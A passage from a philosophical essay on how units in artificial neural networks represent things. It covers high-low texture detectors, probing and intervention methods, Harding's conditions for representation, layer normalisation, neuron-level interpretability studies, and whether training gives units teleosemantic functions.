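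*Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity* (Slapik, 2025) extended this work with networks of two to five layers, all trained on the same colour pictures. First-layer units in the shallowest networks had the strongest preference for one category over the others. Increasing the number of categories weakened this preference but barely changed another measure of the units' selectivity.

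These results fit Akins's 2001 suggestion that specific signals suit animals with simple behaviour, while primates' eyes need to keep more of the image. But the networks of different depths all had the same task, so an animal's eye might send specific signals because its brain does little further processing, not only because its behaviour is simple.

### Texture change or object boundary?

Suppose a high-low unit responds at the edge of a hummingbird's head against blurred leaves. Its activation could be about differences between pixels, a change of texture in the picture, or the place where the bird ends. The activation carries information about all three, so it passes the information test for each.

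Pixel differences are the least plausible candidate for what such a unit represents. Feathers, a microphone's grille and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick have very different patterns of pixels, but they can all activate the same unit. Their common feature is a change from fine texture to coarse. Schulte's argument about surfaces therefore favours the change of texture over any particular pattern of pixels.

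The test of use gives some support to the boundary. The unit for vertical boundaries responds the same way whichever side has the finer texture. Which side is finer would matter for describing the textures, but not for locating the bird's edge, just as the colour of the cross made no difference to M.S.'s tracing.

We can apply the test of error to the MP3 player. Its metal and screen belong to one object, so the high-low unit's signal is false if it means that an object ends there and true if it means that the texture changes. The toad and the pellet raised the same problem. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes the units as providing one piece of evidence for a boundary, which suggests that any mistake belongs to the boundary detector, since the high-low unit's evidence can be correct even where no object ends.

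Constancy also favours the boundary detector over the high-low unit as the one whose signal is about the object's edge. If a photographer brings the leaves into focus, they may look as finely detailed as the feathers. The high-low unit's activation then falls, although the bird still ends in the same place. The boundary detector can still respond to edges or colour contrasts, so its activation should fall less. Photographs of the same bird that differ only in focus could be used to measure the difference.

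### What a probe can show

Researchers often test whether activations carry information about a property by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) illustrates the method with Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. A probe for one square predicts that square's state from the network's activations. If it succeeds on new games, the activations carry information about the board. The article argues that, on theories that explain representation as carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world.

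However, a successful probe may show less than it seems to. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews several limitations of the method. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* warns that a probe may learn to do the task itself instead of revealing what the activations already made available. An untrained network with random weights can preserve much of the information in a picture, so a powerful enough probe might detect a bird in the picture from the network's activations.

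A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Suppose two units both have an activation of 1 when a picture contains a bird and 0 when it doesn't, but the network's answer depends only on the first. A probe on the second unit would be right every time, yet setting that unit to 0 for every picture would change none of the network's answers. Setting the first unit to 0 would stop the network from ever answering "bird".

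Changing activations in this way is called an *intervention*, and it directly tests whether the network uses the information they carry. But setting a unit to 0 may produce a combination of activations that never normally occurs and so disrupt the network in general. Researchers therefore need to compare the effect with that of an equally large change that leaves the relevant information in place.

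In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found connections in InceptionV1 through which information about cars seemed to spread into a set of units for dogs. They thought the network was storing the information there for later units to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later unit uses that combination, so the dog units were not a hidden store of information about cars, though they may have carried it.

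### Harding's conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from how researchers explain a language model's mistakes. Suppose the model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation assumes the model can represent a word's part of speech and can get it wrong.

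Harding gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input during a task. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. These conditions correspond to the tests of information, use and error, and don't include constancy. Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Harding intends them to suit both theories that emphasise a signal's producer, such as Neander's, and theories that emphasise its user, such as Millikan's.

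Each condition has its own test. A probe tests for information. To test for use, Harding proposes an intervention called *ablate*, which removes the information about the property while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged. An intervention called *correct* tests for misrepresentation. In the example, it would change the activation for "waltzes" so that the later layers treated the word as a noun. If the model then accepted the sentence, that would be good evidence that misrepresenting the word had caused the mistake.

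*Representation in large language models* (2025) disagrees with Harding on two points, one of which is whether to tie representation to a particular task. It accepts that doing so can be useful in practice, but argues that a general theory should avoid it. On Harding's account, the same activations could represent a word's part of speech while a model judges grammar, but not while it does another task that doesn't use that information.

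The article also drops the condition about misrepresentation. Harding included it on the grounds that representation should explain success and misrepresentation failure. The article replies that neither explains anything alone. Peacocke's example of the prey animal makes this plausible, since registering a predator as closer than it is may help the animal escape. A model could also represent "waltzes" correctly as a noun and still reject the sentence because of a fault in a later layer.

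This is a good objection to using misrepresentation to identify representations, but it doesn't show that a state can be a representation without being capable of error. All birds have hearts, but people don't identify birds by listening for a heartbeat. If a state could not be inaccurate even in principle, calling it a representation would add little to saying that the system uses the information the state carries.

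Other philosophers would add a condition like Ward's (2026), discussed earlier in connection with *E. coli*, that a state directing action must make a contribution that can be separated from any particular behaviour. It isn't clear that the high-low units direct action, but they would meet a similar condition more easily than the bacterium's motor signal does, because they contribute to units for curves, textures and several kinds of boundary rather than to one fixed response.

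### Why the strongest examples can mislead

Researchers often label a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but the label can be wrong if the unit signals a difference. For example, a simplified high-low unit might subtract the fineness of the texture on the right from the fineness on the left, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and output zero if the result is negative.

| Left side | Right side | Activation |
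|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

An activation of 5 can come from a fairly fine texture next to a smooth one, or from a very fine texture next to a moderately fine one, so it doesn't determine how fine either texture is. But an activation of 10 can come only from the finest texture next to the smoothest. The examples that activate the unit most would therefore all have very fine texture on the left, and someone who looked only at those might call the unit a feather detector. The last row shows why this would be a mistake, since feathers on both sides produce no activation.

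Artificial patterns that vary both sides, like those used for the real high-low units, can reveal this kind of mistake. The problem is especially bad when there is no word for what the unit tracks. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical unit that tracks entropy, a physical measure of disorder. The unit becomes more active when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. A researcher who had labelled it a heat detector might wrongly conclude that it tracks two unrelated things.

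### How normalisation removes overall scale

Many networks also contain steps that turn levels into relative values. In a common method called layer normalisation, the network takes a list of activations, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here are three lists of activations before and after this step.

| Before | Mean | Standard deviation | After |
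|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 1.63 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 16.3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 12, 14, 16 | 14 | 1.63 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

Multiplying every activation by ten, or adding ten to each, does not change the normalised values, so a layer that receives only those values cannot detect either change. Similarly, the signal to the motors of *E. coli* stays the same when all the concentrations rise tenfold. Some networks divide without subtracting the mean, which removes the overall scale but not the effect of adding ten.

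Small activations can therefore matter more than they seem to, because normalisation gives 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 the same values as larger activations in the same proportions. The design described in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear interpretation from 35% to 60%, but it may also have hidden other features. If normalisation follows, some of those features could be hidden in activations too small to notice.

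A network can still represent levels after normalisation. Suppose one unit responds to bright scenes and another to dark ones, with activations of 6 and 2 in sunlight and 2 and 6 in shade. After normalisation they are 1 and −1 in sunlight and −1 and 1 in shade. Later layers can still tell the scenes apart because the level of light determines which unit is more active. Language models also usually keep a running total of activations, called the *residual stream*, that bypasses each normalisation step, so the network as a whole doesn't necessarily lose the original scale.

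### Does each neuron have one main job?

For several years, many researchers thought single neurons were the wrong units to interpret, because each one seemed to respond to several unrelated things. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by using directions that are almost at right angles. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) therefore used a sparse autoencoder. This second network re-expresses a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

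In 2026 several groups argued that individual neurons are easier to understand than they had seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's activity as features from sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron *poles* in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative has two clear poles. About 7% of poles had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

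Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what they count as one function. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other activations seemed unrelated, but many of these occurred when the next word was "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

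In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of activations in a related model's specialised layers to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one far more important than the rest, although some had several important roles. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

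The first of those results came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed to keep the error within the same 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The larger number makes it harder to explain a whole prediction neuron by neuron, but inneratom-ai acknowledges that this result doesn't test Cammarata's 90%.

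Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This differs from Cammarata's claim because a neuron could add one concept in one sentence and an unrelated concept in another without ever adding both at once.

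One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the output "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention John. The neuron's single function is clear from its output but not from those inputs.

The clear label doesn't settle what the neuron is about. A program and an evangelist have little in common except their name, so the neuron's function seems to be to make the word "John" more likely, not to represent a particular John. It could do this perfectly without representing anything, just as a piano key produces a note without being about it. To say the neuron was *wrong* to add "John", we need a standard, such as what the next word should have been.

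A neuron's state may have content even if the neuron is hard to label neatly, because a neuron, like a cold receptor, may be ambiguous alone but informative in combination with others.

Labels can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire studies (Cammarata's and its companion), testingthewaters (2026) points out that people began studying networks this way partly to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations. A description that works on ordinary text may not be enough for that. For example, someone who had only watched toads catch dark prey on light ground would not have discovered that they snap at the wrong end of a white worm.

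Interventions are better evidence than labels of whether the network responds to a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that adding the outputs of selected neurons steers a model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training, so later layers must respond to those outputs. But a model can respond to an added signal that it doesn't rely on in normal use, so removing the neurons is a better test of what they normally do.

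### Can training supply a function?

Teleosemantics could take its standard of error from a network's training history, even though the network has no ancestors that survived because of its high-low units. Suppose raising one weight by 0.01 would reduce the network's average error by 0.002. Training then raises that weight, and it adjusts all the weights this way many times. A unit can therefore have its weights *because* of how its activations affected the network's error, which is the kind of explanation teleosemantics needs.

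This is close to Dretske's idea that learning recruits a state to cause a movement because of what the state indicates. It also fits the theory of the philosopher Nicholas Shea, which Harding uses as an illustration. In Shea's theory, a behaviour can become a system's function through learning as well as selection. Harding points out that the function may be easier to state for a network than for an animal, because engineers write down the objective that training optimises.

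Harding also sees complications. Engineers train a language model on one objective and then adjust it with others, so more than one objective may explain a unit's present role. People also use models for tasks that no objective specified, and it isn't clear whether what a model learns from examples in a prompt can give its states new functions.

Another difficulty is saying what training selects. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, considers treating circuits, groups of connected units that do something together, as the things that survive or disappear during training. The predictions depend on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment. Biologists studying animals can at least start with whole organisms that reproduce, but training changes the weights of a single network, and nothing in the procedure marks where one circuit ends and another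 begins.

A unit's role can also change during training. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". It makes more sense to define the neuron's function by what has recently kept its connections in place, as some biologists do for organs whose use has changed. If its function depended on what first made it useful, its response to "do it yourself" would be a mistake.

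The training objective also affects what could count as an error. An image network succeeds when it gives a photograph the same label that people gave it, so finding a bird's edges is useful insofar as it helps to identify the bird. A language model is first trained to predict text. If a text asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and continues with "John", then predicting "John" is correct by that standard, whoever wrote the Gospel. Who actually wrote it matters only insofar as it affects what people write. Later training that rewards accurate answers could bring the standard closer to the truth, if the people or programs giving the rewards can recognise it.

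Training does not settle what the high-low units represent, just as selection did not settle it for the toad. The units were useful because they responded to changes of texture, and such changes often occur where objects end. One can follow Neander and say that they represent the change of texture, or follow Millikan and say that they represent the boundary.

But researchers can rerun a network's training, which nobody can do with the evolution of toads. They could train a network on pictures in which texture changes as often as usual, but never at the edges of objects. If high-low units still appeared but no longer fed boundary detectors, the usual correlation between texture changes and boundaries would explain why the units normally feed those detectors, but not why they exist. If the units didn't appear, the correlation would help explain why they exist, which would strengthen Millikan's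 case for saying that they are about boundaries.
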